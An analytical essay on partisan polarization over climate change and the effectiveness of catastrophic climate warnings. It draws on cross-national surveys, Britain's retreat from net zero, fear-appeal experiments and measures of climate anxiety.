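Historians can document the campaign's plans and spending, and experiments show that seeing denial messages lowers people's belief in climate change. But nobody has measured how many people saw the campaign's messages over three decades, or what they would have believed otherwise. The campaign may have had more effect through politicians, who could take both its money and its arguments. *From Doubt to Distrust* argues that manufactured doubt is an incomplete explanation, and that it fits today's partisan gap less and less well.

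A third factor may have caused both the campaign and the politicians' opposition. Lindvall's *Den konfliktfyllda amerikanska klimatpolitiken* traces the Republican Party's close ties to fossil-fuel interests to the energy crisis of the 1970s, long before most voters had heard of global warming. Egan and Mullin note that the climate divide grew alongside general polarization in American politics, so the parties might have split over the climate whatever Gore or the oil companies did. General polarization cannot be the full explanation, because Guber found a sharper party divide on global warming than on a range of other problems. Comparing the United States with countries whose parties did not divide is another way to separate these causes.

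### How much responsibility advocates bear

If Republican voters mainly followed their own leaders, the advocates' mistake was to neglect Republican politicians, as AI Impacts argues. If the denial campaign swayed those leaders, most of the blame belongs to the people who paid for it. If solution aversion was the cause, more of the blame falls on advocates who tied their warnings to one kind of remedy. *A Surprising Kind of Polarization We Don't Talk About*, from Outrage Overload, reports that Campbell and his colleague Adrienne Kafka now advise campaigners to offer several remedies, because people who dislike the only one on offer may stop thinking the problem deserves attention.

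The backlash theory is the most troubling one for advocates because it implies that an accurate warning from a Democrat made some Republicans less likely to believe it. Even if Gore contributed to the divide in this way, he could still have been right to speak, unless someone less partisan could have drawn as much attention. The evidence that voters follow their own party is stronger than the evidence that they react against the other, so the case for recruiting prominent Republicans early is stronger than the case for asking prominent Democrats to keep quiet.

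## Why climate opinion divides by party in some countries more than others

Hornsey, Harris and Fielding (2018), in *Relationships among conspiratorial beliefs, conservatism and climate scepticism across nations*, found that conservatives in most countries are not sceptical of human-caused warming, which suggests that conservatism itself does not cause the doubt. In 2016 they asked 5,323 people in 25 countries and territories about their politics and the cause of climate change. A positive correlation in the table means that people further to the right, or more conservative, were more sceptical.

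| | Left to right | Margin of error | Liberal to conservative |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 0.44 | 0.30 to 0.57 | 0.33 |
| Australia | 0.30 | 0.15 to 0.45 | 0.10 |
| Canada | 0.16 | 0.01 to 0.32 | 0.28 |
| United Kingdom | 0.08 | −0.08 to 0.25 | 0.06 |
| Germany | −0.04 | −0.21 to 0.13 | 0.04 |
| China | −0.02 | −0.18 to 0.15 | 0.03 |
| India | −0.20 | −0.37 to −0.04 | −0.14 |
| Average of all 25 | 0.09 | 0.04 to 0.15 | 0.08 |

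Left–right political position accounted for 19% of the variation in climate scepticism (the squared correlation) in the United States, 9% in Australia, and less than 1% in the United Kingdom, Germany and China. The correlation was higher in the United States than in every other country studied, and only the difference from Australia could easily be due to chance.

The figures for single countries are rough, because each sample had only about 200 people. Among 25 countries, about one would look significant by chance alone, and India's negative figure could be that one. Political labels also mean different things in different countries. Australia's main conservative party is the Liberal Party, which may be why the second scale predicts so little there. In China "left" can mean loyalty to state socialism, and voters cannot choose between parties, so a correlation near zero doesn't prove that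 the Chinese public is united. *Political Orientation Moderates the Relationship Between Climate Change Beliefs and Worry* raises the same problem within Europe, where the labels may bring to mind economics in one country and immigration in another. The patterns also change over time. *An (Un)Holy Trinity* cites a 2017 Polish survey in which conservatives were less supportive of environmental activities, although some researchers, relying on data from 2008, thought former communist countries had no such divide.

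Newer surveys also find a modest gap in most places. *The differential impact of climate interventions along the political divide* compared the more liberal and more conservative halves of each country's sample, among about 4,300 people in 60 countries who had seen no climate message. The liberal half averaged 81 out of 100 on belief in climate change and 71 on support for climate policies, compared with 74 and 67 for the conservative half. Both halves averaged about five trees in an optional tree-planting task. Most participants were volunteers or easy to reach, so these averages may be higher than the general public's.

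Politicians are more divided over climate change than the people they represent. Kotz, Giese and colleagues (2026), in *Ideological polarization on anthropogenic climate change is stronger among politicians*, surveyed 18,281 citizens and 714 politicians in eight countries. On a 1 to 7 scale of belief in human-caused warming, left-leaning citizens averaged about 5.5 and right-leaning citizens 4.9, while left-leaning politicians averaged 6.2 and right-leaning politicians 4.5. The gap was wider among politicians in all eight countries, though in some too few politicians answered for a reliable estimate. This fits the American evidence that politicians divided first, but people who enter politics may hold stronger views on most subjects, and one survey cannot show who influenced whom.

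### Doubting the danger and refusing the cost

A person can accept that humans are warming the planet and still oppose a fuel tax. *Long-run trends in partisan polarization of climate policy-relevant attitudes across countries* (Caldwell, Cohen and Vivyan, 2024) measured partisan division over beliefs about climate change separately from division over willingness to make sacrifices for the environment, in 36 countries between 1993 and 2020. It used one survey question on how dangerous climate change is and three on whether people would pay much higher prices, pay much higher taxes or accept a lower standard of living to protect the environment.

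For each country and year, the researchers calculated the share of variation in answers that party support accounts for. Suppose supporters of two equally large parties average 4 and 2 on a five-point scale, and answers within each party have a standard deviation of 1. The variance is then 1 between the parties and 1 within them, so party accounts for 1 ÷ (1 + 1) = 50% of the variation. If the averages were 3.5 and 2.5, the share would be 0.25 ÷ (0.25 + 1) = 20%. Unlike a correlation with left-right position, this measure also captures disagreement between parties that do not fit neatly on a left-right scale.

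In 14 countries, party came to account for clearly more of the variation in climate concern. Five of these were English-speaking (the United States, Australia, New Zealand, Canada and Britain) and nine were in Western Europe. In the other 22 countries, mostly in Eastern Europe, Asia and Latin America, party accounted for little of the variation throughout the period.

In English-speaking countries, party supporters divided faster and further over the danger of climate change than over the cost of environmental protection. In Western Europe, they tended to be further apart on the cost. In Germany, for example, party predicted people's willingness to pay for environmental protection by the last survey better than it predicted their views on private enterprise and income inequality, which parties have traditionally fought over. Almost all of the German trend in climate concern came from supporters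 of the Greens and of right-wing populist parties such as Alternative for Germany (AfD), whereas in the United States and Britain, supporters of the main parties moved apart.

The trends hardly changed when Caldwell and colleagues adjusted for the overall spread of opinion in each country. That suggests partisan sorting, though the surveys cannot show whether people changed their views or switched parties. The questions about cost also mention "the environment", so they are only a proxy for views on climate policy.

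In the eight-country survey, belief in human-caused warming predicted support for more expensive air tickets about twice as strongly among politicians as among citizens (0.48 standard deviations of support per standard deviation of belief, compared with 0.22). For electric car subsidies, the relationship was similar in both groups.

### Five explanations against the cases

Fossil fuels are the most obvious possible explanation. Hornsey and colleagues found a stronger link between right-wing politics and scepticism in countries that emit more carbon per person. They treat these emissions as a rough measure of how much companies and consumers stand to lose. The Loop's *Domestic fossil fuel reserves help determine right-wing populist positions on green policies* cites a study by Sondre Båtstrand, who found that not all conservative parties opposed climate policy and that their positions depended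 on their country's fossil fuel resources.

*Political divide in climate change opinions is stronger in some countries* (2023) reports that the partisan divide is wider in countries that consume more fossil fuel but narrower in American states that do, perhaps because Democrats in coal states also depend on the industry. China burns more coal than any other country, yet whether people were on the left or right did not predict their climate opinions there. New Zealand produces little oil or coal, but its parties' supporters are among the most divided over climate concern. Fossil fuel interests may matter mainly where parties compete for office and one of them sides with the industry.

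Two-party politics alone does not explain why climate opinion divides by party more in some countries than in others. The United States and Australia each have two dominant blocs, so when one turns against climate policy, nearly half the electorate can follow. But opinion also divided by party in New Zealand, which has elected its parliament by proportional representation since 1996. Britain has long had winner-take-all elections, yet its two largest parties agreed about the climate for years.

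Rupert Murdoch's ownership of newspapers cannot explain why the British press recently turned against climate policy. Critics often blame his companies for political division over climate. They own the *Sun* and the *Times* in Britain, have a large share of the Australian newspaper market and run Fox News in the United States. Carbon Brief's *UK newspaper editorial opposition to climate action overtakes support for first time* (2026) counted 98 editorials against climate action in 2025 and 46 in favour. All 98 appeared in right-leaning papers, including the *Daily Mail* and the *Daily Telegraph*, which Murdoch does not own. A few years earlier, when Conservative governments supported climate action, the right-leaning papers had warmed to it too, and Murdoch's companies already owned the *Sun* and the *Times*. The papers may still have encouraged the party's turn against climate action.

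Populist parties explain much more of the partisan divide in continental Europe than in the United States. Using a 2016 survey, Kulin (2020) found that Europeans with nationalist attitudes were more likely to be sceptical about climate change and to oppose taxes on fossil fuels. Nationalism predicted opposition to those taxes better than left–right ideology did. *Populism's Many Faces*, a study of more than 28,000 people in 26 countries by Kim, Henry and colleagues, linked right-wing populism to more scepticism and left-wing populism to less. The American divide predates Donald Trump's candidacy, so populist parties cannot explain it.

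The last possible explanation is the cost of policy. Hornsey and colleagues compare climate change with the hole in the ozone layer, which also led scientists to call for limits on an industry. Governments agreed to phase out the chemicals responsible, and no popular movement of ozone sceptics appeared, perhaps because cheap substitutes were on the way. The Loop's *Left and right's climate support affected differently by cost increase* reports that right-leaning voters withdraw more support than left-leaning voters as a policy becomes more expensive. They also say they worry less about the climate when the cost is high, which resembles solution aversion. That finding came from an exploratory analysis, so it needs repeating. The prospect of costs might help explain the American split of 1997, but costs actually paid cannot, since the Kyoto Protocol never took effect in the United States.

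No single explanation fits all these cases. They are easier to explain if opinion divides once a party takes a side, and divides most when that party is one of the largest. The other factors would then help explain why only some conservative parties turned against climate policy.

### What a few dozen countries can show

Comparisons between countries are much more useful for ruling out simple claims than for choosing between causes. For example, the British and German figures are hard to reconcile with the idea that right-wing views always produce strong scepticism. But with 25 countries, a national characteristic must have a correlation of about 0.4 with the size of the divide before researchers can distinguish it from chance, so they will miss many weaker influences.

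The characteristics also tend to occur together. The United States and Australia, for example, both have high emissions, two dominant political blocs, and media outlets with the same owner. Too few countries have one of these characteristics without the others for a statistical model to separate their effects. The direction of influence is also uncertain, because a party may oppose climate policy to please voters who already disliked it. Hornsey and colleagues add that climate scepticism may push people to the political right.

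Following one country over time avoids some of these problems. Anything that stayed the same, such as its electoral system or its coal reserves, cannot by itself explain why opinion changed. Britain has changed enough in the past few years to make this approach useful.

### Britain's late break

Only five members of parliament voted against Britain's Climate Change Act in 2008, according to BusinessGreen's *What Kemi Badenoch means for the UK's fragile consensus on climate change*. In 2019 Theresa May's Conservative government proposed a legal target of net zero by 2050, when Britain would remove as much greenhouse gas from the air as it still emitted. The BBC's *How the political consensus on climate change has shattered* reports that parliament approved the target without a vote because there was so little disagreement.

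The Conservatives began to retreat in September 2023, when their government delayed some climate measures because of the cost but said it remained committed to the goal. By October 2025 they were promising to repeal the Act, and Reform UK, a right-wing populist party that led the polls, was threatening to cancel clean energy contracts (Semafor's *The UK's climate consensus fractures* (2025)).

Voters have moved too, but mainly on policy. *Net Zero by 2050 law loses majority support* (Fisher, 2026) reports that approval of the net zero law was 60% in 2019 and 59% in July 2023, then fell to 46% by August 2026. Disapproval rose from 8% to 19% between 2019 and 2026, and more people now have no firm view. The share who say climate change is mostly due to humans barely changed over the same period, from 61% to 60%.

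| Share of British adults who | 2019 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| accept human causes and approve of the law | 47% | 35% |
| accept human causes but do not approve | 14% | 25% |
| do not accept human causes but approve | 13% | 10% |
| neither accept human causes nor approve | 26% | 30% |

Most of the decline in approval came from people who accept the science, so persuading more Britons that humans cause warming would not address the main reason for it.

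The decline is steepest on the right. King's College London's *UK's sense of urgency on net zero and support for climate policies* (2026) reports a survey of 4,027 people in August 2025. Among 2024 Labour voters, 79% wanted net zero by 2050 or sooner, compared with 53% of Conservative voters and 26% of Reform voters. The 53-point gap between Labour and Reform voters is nearly as wide as the gap between American parties on the cause of warming, though the questions differ.

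Some analysts think that talk of a backlash is exaggerated. IPPR, a progressive think tank, argues in *Apathy and opposition* that support fell sharply among right-wing politicians after the 2024 election but held steady among the public. The YouGov polls behind this claim ended in October 2025, but Utility Week reports that Climate Barometer polling before the May 2026 local elections still found 63% of the public and 32% of Reform supporters in favour of net zero. Fisher told respondents that the target means heavily cutting fossil fuel use and let them say they neither approved nor disapproved, which 28% did. Wording probably explains much of the difference in the level of support, but it is less likely to explain the 14-point fall in Fisher's figures, since he used the same question each year.

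The order of events suggests that politicians influenced voters. Energy prices soared in 2022, yet approval of the law was higher in July 2023 than in April 2022, and the lasting decline appeared in polls taken after the government's retreat. Persuasion UK's *Opposition and apathy* dates the split among politicians and the media to 2022 and finds that it has started to reach right-leaning voters. Cost must also matter, because support for taxing foods that harm the environment fell from 71% to 58% between 2024 and 2025 among Green voters, who are unlikely to have been following Reform. *Cop out?* (Paul, 2026) reports that worries about the cost of living have displaced environmental issues for many voters and politicians. Since living costs, Reform's popularity and the Conservatives' position all changed within a few years, the polls cannot show how much each contributed.

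A consensus on climate policy can break down even after many years. Britain's lasted about 15 years after the Climate Change Act, then broke down within two or three. It is harder to tell whether belief in the science is now dividing by party too. The national level of belief has held steady, but that is weak evidence against a divide, because the American level also barely moved after 2003 while Democrats and Republicans moved far apart.

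Some politicians on the British right are already disputing the science. Reform's leader, Nigel Farage, has questioned the scientific consensus, and the London School of Economics described a Reform conference where speakers confidently offered other explanations for warming, such as changes in cloud cover. But More in Common's *Local and Devolved Elections Climate Report* (2026) found that Reform supporters are still more likely to be worried about climate change than not, even though about two-thirds of Reform voters oppose climate initiatives.

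## Whether catastrophic warnings lead people to act or give up

Wallace-Wells wrote to frighten people out of complacency about the climate, and Mann objects that frightened people may give up. Psychologists had much the same argument about health warnings decades earlier. In many experiments a scarier message made people more likely to protect themselves, but in others it had the opposite effect. In *Putting the fear back into fear appeals* (1992), the communication researcher Kim Witte proposed the extended parallel process model to explain both results.

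### Threat first, then efficacy

According to Witte (1995), in *Generating Effective Risk Messages*, a person who hears a warning first judges the threat, meaning how severe the harm would be and how likely it is to happen to her. If the threat seems trivial or irrelevant, she pays no further attention. If it seems serious, she becomes afraid and judges efficacy, meaning whether the recommended response would work and whether she could carry it out. If she is confident of both, she acts to control the danger. Otherwise she controls her fear by avoiding the subject, denying the risk or deciding that someone is trying to manipulate her. The greater the threat seems, the stronger either reaction is.

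Suppose a leaflet warns that global warming will bring deadly heatwaves to a city, and asks residents to phone their representative in support of a clean electricity bill. The model predicts these responses:

| | She thinks the bill would help and her call would count | She thinks the bill is useless or nobody would listen |
|---|---|---|
| She thinks heatwaves threaten her family | She phones | She throws the leaflet away, or decides that scientists exaggerate |
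| She thinks heatwaves are no threat to her | She sees no reason to phone | She ignores the leaflet |

Witte's example of a low threat with an easy remedy is radon, a gas that seeps into houses and can cause lung cancer. In 1988 American officials said 80 million households should test for it. The test was simple and cheap, but few people responded, because they thought their homes were safer than average. After the Chernobyl nuclear accident, by contrast, people living near two French nuclear sites already took the threat seriously. Only 11% wanted to know more about the risk of an accident, while 40% wanted to know how the authorities would protect them if one happened.

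The model also predicts a critical point at which a threat seems greater than a person's ability to deal with it, and the person gives up. For example, a man might rate his ability to deal with a threat at 6 out of 10. A message that raises his sense of threat from 3 to 5 would make him more likely to act, but one that raises it to 8 would make him give up. If he rated his ability at 9, the scarier message would work better. Wallace-Wells and Mann could therefore both be right about different readers.

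This flexibility is also a weakness, because threat and efficacy have no common unit and a researcher can explain almost any result afterwards by deciding that the audience had or hadn't passed its critical point. Climate change is a harder case than Witte's examples of sunscreen and condoms, which protect the person who uses them whatever anyone else does. Someone who wants to slow global warming has to believe that other people will act too.

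### The record outside climate change

In *Appealing to Fear*, Tannenbaum and colleagues (2015) combined results from 127 articles on frightening messages, with about 27,000 participants. On average, the messages moved attitudes, intentions and behaviour 0.29 standard deviations in the intended direction. Messages that told people how to protect themselves had larger effects, but those that didn't still had a positive effect on average. The team identified no circumstances in which fear appeals backfired. These results support Witte's advice to include a remedy, but not the prediction that people will turn away if they hear a threat without one.

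Critics dispute this favourable verdict. *Fear appeals to promote better health behaviors* describes a long debate in which Kok and colleagues argue that fear appeals trigger defensive reactions and work only in very rare cases. Such appeals have backfired in some experiments. *Misinformation lingers in memory* describes one by Nyhan and colleagues, in which pictures of sick children strengthened parents' belief in the false claim that vaccines cause autism.

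Behaviour is also much harder to change than opinion. *Message Effectiveness of Fear Appeals in Vaccination Communication Campaigns* reviewed 54 articles and found that fear appeals generally had favourable effects on attitudes and intentions. Only one of the studies checked whether people got vaccinated, and in that study the frightening message made no difference.

### Early climate experiments

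*Fear Won't Do It* (O'Neill and Nicholson-Cole, 2009) reports two studies of how people respond to images and symbols of climate change. Frightening ones attracted attention but seldom made people feel personally engaged. Unthreatening ones that related to everyday concerns engaged people most. Feeling engaged by an image doesn't mean someone will join a campaign or change their vote, so these findings don't prove that fear fails, though campaigners have often cited them as proof.

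Matthew Feinberg and Robb Willer suggested that dire warnings might backfire because many people believe the world is basically fair. A disaster that will harm innocent children contradicts this belief, and those who hold it may protect it by doubting the disaster. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Dire Messages About Global Warming Can Backfire, Study Shows*, the 97 Berkeley undergraduates in the first experiment of Feinberg and Willer's paper *Apocalypse Soon?* (2011) rated how just they thought the world was. They then read an article on global warming that ended with either terrible consequences or possible solutions. Among students who believed strongly in a just world, the bleak ending increased scepticism and the hopeful one reduced it.

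The second experiment had only 45 participants. According to Scientific American's *Why dire climate warnings boost skepticism*, half unscrambled sentences such as "Somehow justice will always prevail" and half unscrambled sentences with the opposite message. After seeing dire warnings, the first group was more sceptical than the second. But an experiment with about 22 people in each group can reliably detect only differences above 0.8 standard deviations, far larger than climate messages usually produce. In *The Effects of Dire and Solvable Messages on Belief in Climate Change* (2021), Willer, Abeles and colleagues, including Feinberg, acknowledged that the original experiments were too small and proposed repeating them with 6,860 people.

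Results that favour fear have been unreliable too. In 2018 Skurka and colleagues found that a threatening climate message made young adults see more risk and intend to do more activism. They repeated the experiment with the same materials and a similar sample in *Emotional Appeals, Climate Change, and Young Adults*, and found neither effect.

Chapman, Lickel and Markowitz (2017), in *Reassessing Emotion in Climate Change Communication*, object to the search for a rule such as "use hope, not fear". They argue that emotions are part of how people keep reassessing a problem, not levers a communicator can pull to produce a behaviour. On this view, an article might frighten a woman in the morning, and a conversation with a friend might leave her determined by the evening. Researchers who questioned her right after she read the article would record only her fear.

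### The dispute over *The Uninhabitable Earth*

In July 2017, *New York* magazine published Wallace-Wells's article, which described famine, lethal heat and economic collapse. It became the most-read article in the magazine's history.

Mann responded within days, first on Facebook and then in the *Washington Post*, with Susan Joy Hassol and Tom Toles. He said the article exaggerated the danger of a sudden release of methane from thawing permafrost and misread a correction to one satellite data set as evidence that the planet was warming twice as fast as scientists had thought. He also objected that presenting the problem as unsolvable encourages hopelessness. According to the *Post* headline, doomsday scenarios are as harmful as climate change denial.

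The magazine corrected the passage on satellites and published an annotated version that gave sources for the article's claims. Wallace-Wells replied that he had deliberately described the worst outcomes rather than the most likely ones, and that complacency was much more common than fatalism.

If he was right about complacency, a message could discourage some people and still do good overall. In an invented example, 70 of every 100 people are complacent, 20 are active and 10 have given up. A frightening article prompts a tenth of the complacent to act (7 people) and discourages a fifth of the active (4 people), a net gain of 3. If 30 were complacent and 60 active, the same article would prompt 3 people to act and discourage 12, a net loss of 9. Mann's objection therefore becomes stronger as more people become active.

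McQueen (2018) notes that fear appeals promise to make climate change more salient, but that critics also consider them contrary to democratic values. Experiments can test whether frightened readers act, but they can't settle this objection, because it is about principle rather than effects.

### Almost the same words in 63 countries

In a 63-country experiment, Vlasceanu and colleagues tested a negative emotion message that closely follows the opening paragraph of Wallace-Wells's article, including its warning that readers worried about rising seas are "barely scratching the surface of what terrors are possible". About 5,000 people saw the message, with pictures, and rated how hopeful, scared and helpless they felt before and after.

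| Outcome | Average effect of the doom message | Effect on people with less belief in climate change |
|---|---|---|
| Willingness to share climate information | Up 12.1%, the largest gain of the 11 interventions | Also up |
| Belief in climate change | Smaller than the best intervention's 2.3% | Not singled out in the results |
| Support for climate policies | No clear loss | Down among people whose belief was below about 65 out of 100 |
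| Pages of a dull task completed to plant trees | Down | No sign of an exception |

People offered to share a tip rather than a warning, namely that giving up meat and dairy at two meals out of three could cut emissions from food by 60%. Fear seems to have made people more willing to pass on practical advice, which one would not expect if they had given up. But sharing takes little effort, and the question left out the third of participants who didn't use social media.

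Under Witte's model, people who see no threat should ignore a warning, but policy support fell among doubters compared with similar people in the control group. They may have seen the warning as an attempt to manipulate them. If so, sending everyone the same frightening message could gain attention from believers but lose some support among doubters.

The tree-planting result seems to be the best evidence that doom makes people give up, but the length of the interventions may also explain it. The interventions that reduced planting took the longest, so participants may have run out of time or patience. Writing a letter to a child of the future, a much more hopeful exercise, also reduced planting. When Vlasceanu and colleagues adjusted for time, five interventions appeared to increase planting, but the doom message was not one of them. This adjustment was exploratory, and participants partly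 chose how long to spend. The team also suggests that vivid accounts of harm may have made planting a few trees seem futile.

In a linked study, academics and members of the public tried to predict the American results, and neither group accurately predicted the effects on tree planting. The original experiment did not pair the doom text with a remedy, so it did not test the central claim of Witte's theory, that how people respond to fear depends on efficacy.

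### Messages with something to do

*A megastudy of behavioral interventions* (Goldwert, Constantino and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 messages on 31,324 Americans, focusing on advocacy. The most consistently effective message described how the Sunrise Movement, a youth climate campaign, had helped advance climate policy through the Inflation Reduction Act, and how taking part in such campaigns makes people happier and connects them with others. This message raised public advocacy, such as joining a mailing list or promising to attend a march, by 10 points on a 100-point index, and political advocacy by 6 points on a separate index.

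Feinberg and Willer, with Kylie Fuller, supplied a message that combined fear with a remedy. It described stronger hurricanes, droughts and heatwaves that would hurt children and the poor most, then told participants that people could prevent this injustice by acting together. Participants who read it did not give up. Adjusted for the time each message took, it raised public advocacy by 4 points, compared with 8 for the hopeful message about success.

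Hope may not have made the difference. The Sunrise message described a real campaign that had won something, so it may have been more convincing about efficacy. In follow-up experiments, Goldwert and colleagues found that efficacy and positive emotion each contributed, and that they worked better together than either did alone.

Some of the other successful messages emphasized harm. One warned that pollution was tainting America's sacred landscapes and that people must fight it before it was too late. It raised donations to environmental groups more than any other message, and it increased financial advocacy among Republicans, whom most of the messages hardly affected. Another asked people about the costs of climate change to households, such as higher food and energy prices, then suggested ways to get involved. It produced the largest increase in promises to fly less and eat less beef. Both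 messages described losses to people's own country or household rather than the end of civilization.

Messages also differed in which actions they encouraged. An appeal to patriotism was the most effective at getting people to write a letter to their representative, which the researchers then delivered. It multiplied the odds of writing by 1.27, equivalent to a rise from 41% in the control group to about 47%.

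Giving people a task is not enough. *Behavioral interventions motivate action to address climate change*, which compared many strategies, found that telling people the size of their own carbon footprint did not motivate them. A footprint calculator shows people what they could change but gives them little reason to think the change would matter.

### Warnings repeated for months

Most of these effects were immediate. Goldwert and colleagues contacted their participants again after two weeks and found no remaining differences in advocacy, but only about a quarter replied, too few to show whether the effects had lasted. In ordinary life people hear climate warnings for years. Repetition might strengthen the effect of a frightening message, wear it out or push more people past Witte's critical point. (It might also leave some of them in lasting distress, which a single reading can't show.)

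Two longer experiments suggest that repeated contact can increase activism. *Mobilising climate action with moral appeals in a smartphone-based 8-week field experiment* found that people who received moral arguments for climate action had a 34% higher rate of civic and political action, such as talking about the climate and joining campaign groups, than the control group. The difference was smaller when measured in days, with at least one such action recorded on 18 of 56 days, compared with 16 in the control group.

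Castiglione, Brick and colleagues (2026), in *A climate action intervention increases four psychological motivators*, gave 31 university students in the Netherlands a six-week course to encourage climate action. They followed the students for three months and reported increases in advocacy, activism and civic participation. The control group had only 27 people, so the size of the benefit is uncertain. The course did not rely on catastrophic warnings, and the effect of months of such warnings on activism remains largely untested.

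### When the predicted disaster does not come

A short experiment also ends before anyone can tell whether its warning was accurate. In *Apocalypse Now?* (2021), David Rode and Paul Fischbeck collected 79 predictions of climate catastrophe made since 1970. By the end of 2020, the dates of 48 had passed without the predicted disaster. Some scientists have made this mistake too. In 2012 the Cambridge ocean physicist Peter Wadhams predicted that Arctic sea ice would disappear in summer by 2015 or 2016, but it did not.

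How much credibility a speaker loses when a warning proves wrong depends on how he worded it. In a hypothetical example, a reader thinks a campaigner is equally likely to be well informed or merely alarmed. She expects his flat predictions to come true 80% of the time if he is well informed and 20% of the time if he is merely alarmed. If he flatly predicts a disaster by 2020 and it doesn't happen, the chance that he is well informed falls from 50% to 0.2 ÷ (0.2 + 0.8) = 20%.

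Suppose he had instead given the disaster a 20% chance. If he is well informed, the chance that it won't happen is 80%, and if he is merely alarmed, it is perhaps 98%. When 2020 passes without the disaster, her confidence in him falls only from 50% to 0.8 ÷ (0.8 + 0.98) = 45%. But his warning was probably less frightening too.

Evidence that false alarms do harm is stronger for weather warnings than for climate warnings. Simmons and Sutter (2009), in *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, found that tornadoes killed and injured more people in parts of the United States where more of the earlier warnings had been false alarms. A tornado warning is specific, and its failure is obvious within an hour. A missed climate deadline may do less harm because few people remember who set it, or more because opponents keep records of failed predictions.

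A forecast can also fail because people acted on it. In 2022 Wallace-Wells wrote in *Beyond Catastrophe* that the world was heading for two to three degrees of warming, roughly half what had seemed likely a few years earlier. He credited cheaper renewable energy and political mobilization, among other things. His critics could reply that the highest forecasts were never likely. A speaker who forecasts what would happen both with and without government action makes it easier for listeners to judge later which explanation is right.

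### Movements need only a few recruits

Experiments mostly report a message's average effect on everyone who saw it, but a protest movement can succeed with a small minority. Extinction Rebellion's founders drew on research by the political scientist Erica Chenoweth, who found that nonviolent campaigns rarely failed once 3.5% of the population took part. Those campaigns mostly aimed to topple governments or win independence, so the figure may not apply to climate policy. But if a small minority is enough, a message that moves a few people to act could be worth sending even if it bores or discourages most of its audience.

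The 63-country experiment could not have detected such an effect. If the doom message had turned one reader in 1,000 into a committed activist, its group of about 5,000 would have contained five. At that rate, an article with 10 million readers would produce 10,000 activists, enough to staff a national movement. A message that drove one in ten existing organizers to despair could also do great damage without changing the average response.

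Mann himself accepts that climate messages need not persuade everyone. *Reply to Loh and Ren* (Sinclair, Cosme and colleagues, 2025), which he co-wrote, argues that mobilizing people who already believe in climate change may work better than trying to convert the minority who deny it. Believers were also the ones who kept supporting climate policy when they read the doom message.

It is hard to tell from real movements whether frightening language recruited people. Extinction Rebellion blocked London's roads in April 2019, Parliament declared a climate emergency on May 1, and the government legislated for net zero in June. But ministers had asked their advisers about a net zero target in October 2018, before the movement's public launch, so this sequence doesn't show that the protests led to the law. Activists who say that fear made them join may be right about themselves, but nobody has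 a comparable record of the people who read the same warnings and withdrew.

### An experiment on real campaigns

Environmental groups could settle much of this by varying the emails they already send. They would randomly assign new subscribers to a year of catastrophic messages, moderate warnings or no warnings. Half of each group would also read about a specific action and evidence that it had worked before. All the emails would be the same length, so that reading time could not explain the results as it might have with tree planting. The researchers would measure each person's sense of threat and efficacy at the start, so that they could not choose the critical point afterwards.

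They would then count donations, meetings attended and cancelled subscriptions, and keep counting after any date given in the warnings had passed. If catastrophic emails without a remedy led to less action than no warnings at all, Mann would be right that messages of doom discourage people from acting. If they led to more, even among people who began with little belief that they could make a difference, Wallace-Wells would have the better case. If the result depended on whether the emails offered a remedy, both men would have reason to change how they write.

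It would take a very large experiment to test whether frightening messages lead a small number of people to become committed volunteers. Detecting a rise from 1 in 1,000 to 2 in 1,000 in the share of people who volunteer regularly would require about 23,500 people in each group. That is nearly five times as many as saw the doom message in the 63-country experiment, but a large campaign could find enough people on its mailing list.

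## How common climate anxiety and fatalism are, and what they do

Mann's objection to doom messages is stronger if many people are already close to despair. Survey estimates of the share of Americans troubled by climate change range from a tenth to two-thirds, mainly because the surveys measure different things under similar names.

### Worry, anxiety, grief and fatalism

Worry is unease about a threat, and most worried people sleep and work as usual. Climate anxiety is persistent distress about climate change, but researchers disagree about whether it has to disrupt a person's life to count. Grief is sorrow over what warming has destroyed or will destroy. Fatalism is the belief that it is too late to act, which a person can hold calmly. *Scoping review*, an overview of research on young people, finds that researchers often define such terms inconsistently and with overlapping meanings.

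The Climate Change Anxiety Scale, by the psychologists Susan Clayton and Bryan Karazsia, is the strictest of the common questionnaires. It asks people how often statements such as "Thinking about climate change makes it difficult for me to sleep" apply to them. Wolstenholme, Steentjes and colleagues (2026) put six of its statements to 2,087 people in Britain for *Examining the relationship between climate concern, climate anxiety and climate action*. Other surveys, such as the poll in YouGov's *Americans are more likely to think climate change will be harmful*, ask about feelings in general. *Global Warming, Emotional Responses, and Mental Health* (2023), from the George Mason University Center for Climate Change Communication, adapted short screening questions for anxiety and depression. The table shows their results alongside those of the regular surveys by the Yale Program on Climate Change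 Communication and the George Mason center.

| What people reported | Sample | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Being at least somewhat worried about global warming | US adults, April 2026 | 66% |
| Feeling moderately or very anxious when thinking about it | US adults, May 2025 | 39% |
| Being very worried about it | US adults, April 2026 | 29% |
| Distress, such as anxiety or grief, because of it | US adult citizens, December 2025 | 23% |
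| Disrupted sleep, concentration, work or social life, averaging more than "rarely" | UK adults, 2022 and 2023 | 14% |
| Feeling nervous or on edge because of it on several of the past 14 days | US adults, December 2022 | 11% |

In December 2022, 64% of Americans were worried, almost the same share as now, so changes over time do not explain the spread. Even the 14% figure for Britain is on the high side, because a person who answered "rarely" to five statements and chose the next step up for the sixth would count as highly anxious.

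### The survey of 10,000 young people

The best-known figures come from *Climate anxiety in children and young people and their beliefs about government* (Hickman, Marks and colleagues, 2021), a survey of 1,000 people aged 16 to 25 in each of ten countries. Overall, 59% were very or extremely worried about climate change. It made 75% think the future is frightening and 56% think humanity is doomed, and 39% were hesitant to have children. Their feelings about climate change harmed the daily lives of 45%, by their own account, and national figures ranged from 26% in the United States to 74% in India and the Philippines.

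The 45% figure comes from a single yes-or-no question, in which Hickman and colleagues asked whether feelings about climate change negatively affected at least one of a list of activities that included eating, sleeping, work, having fun and spending time in nature. A student who had lost one night's sleep after a documentary and a student who had stopped going to school could both answer yes.

Yes-or-no questions can also encourage people to agree with whatever they read. In the Philippines, 90% said climate change made them feel afraid and 48% said it made them feel indifferent, so more than a third must have said both. Hickman and colleagues reply that people agreed with negative statements more often than with positive ones, which wouldn't happen if they were agreeing with everything. Translation is another difficulty. In Finland, 54% felt sad, the smallest share of any country surveyed,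 but 58% felt grief, the second-largest share. In Portugal, 71% felt sad, one of the largest shares, but 23% felt grief, the smallest. The Finnish and Portuguese words for grief probably don't mean quite the same thing.

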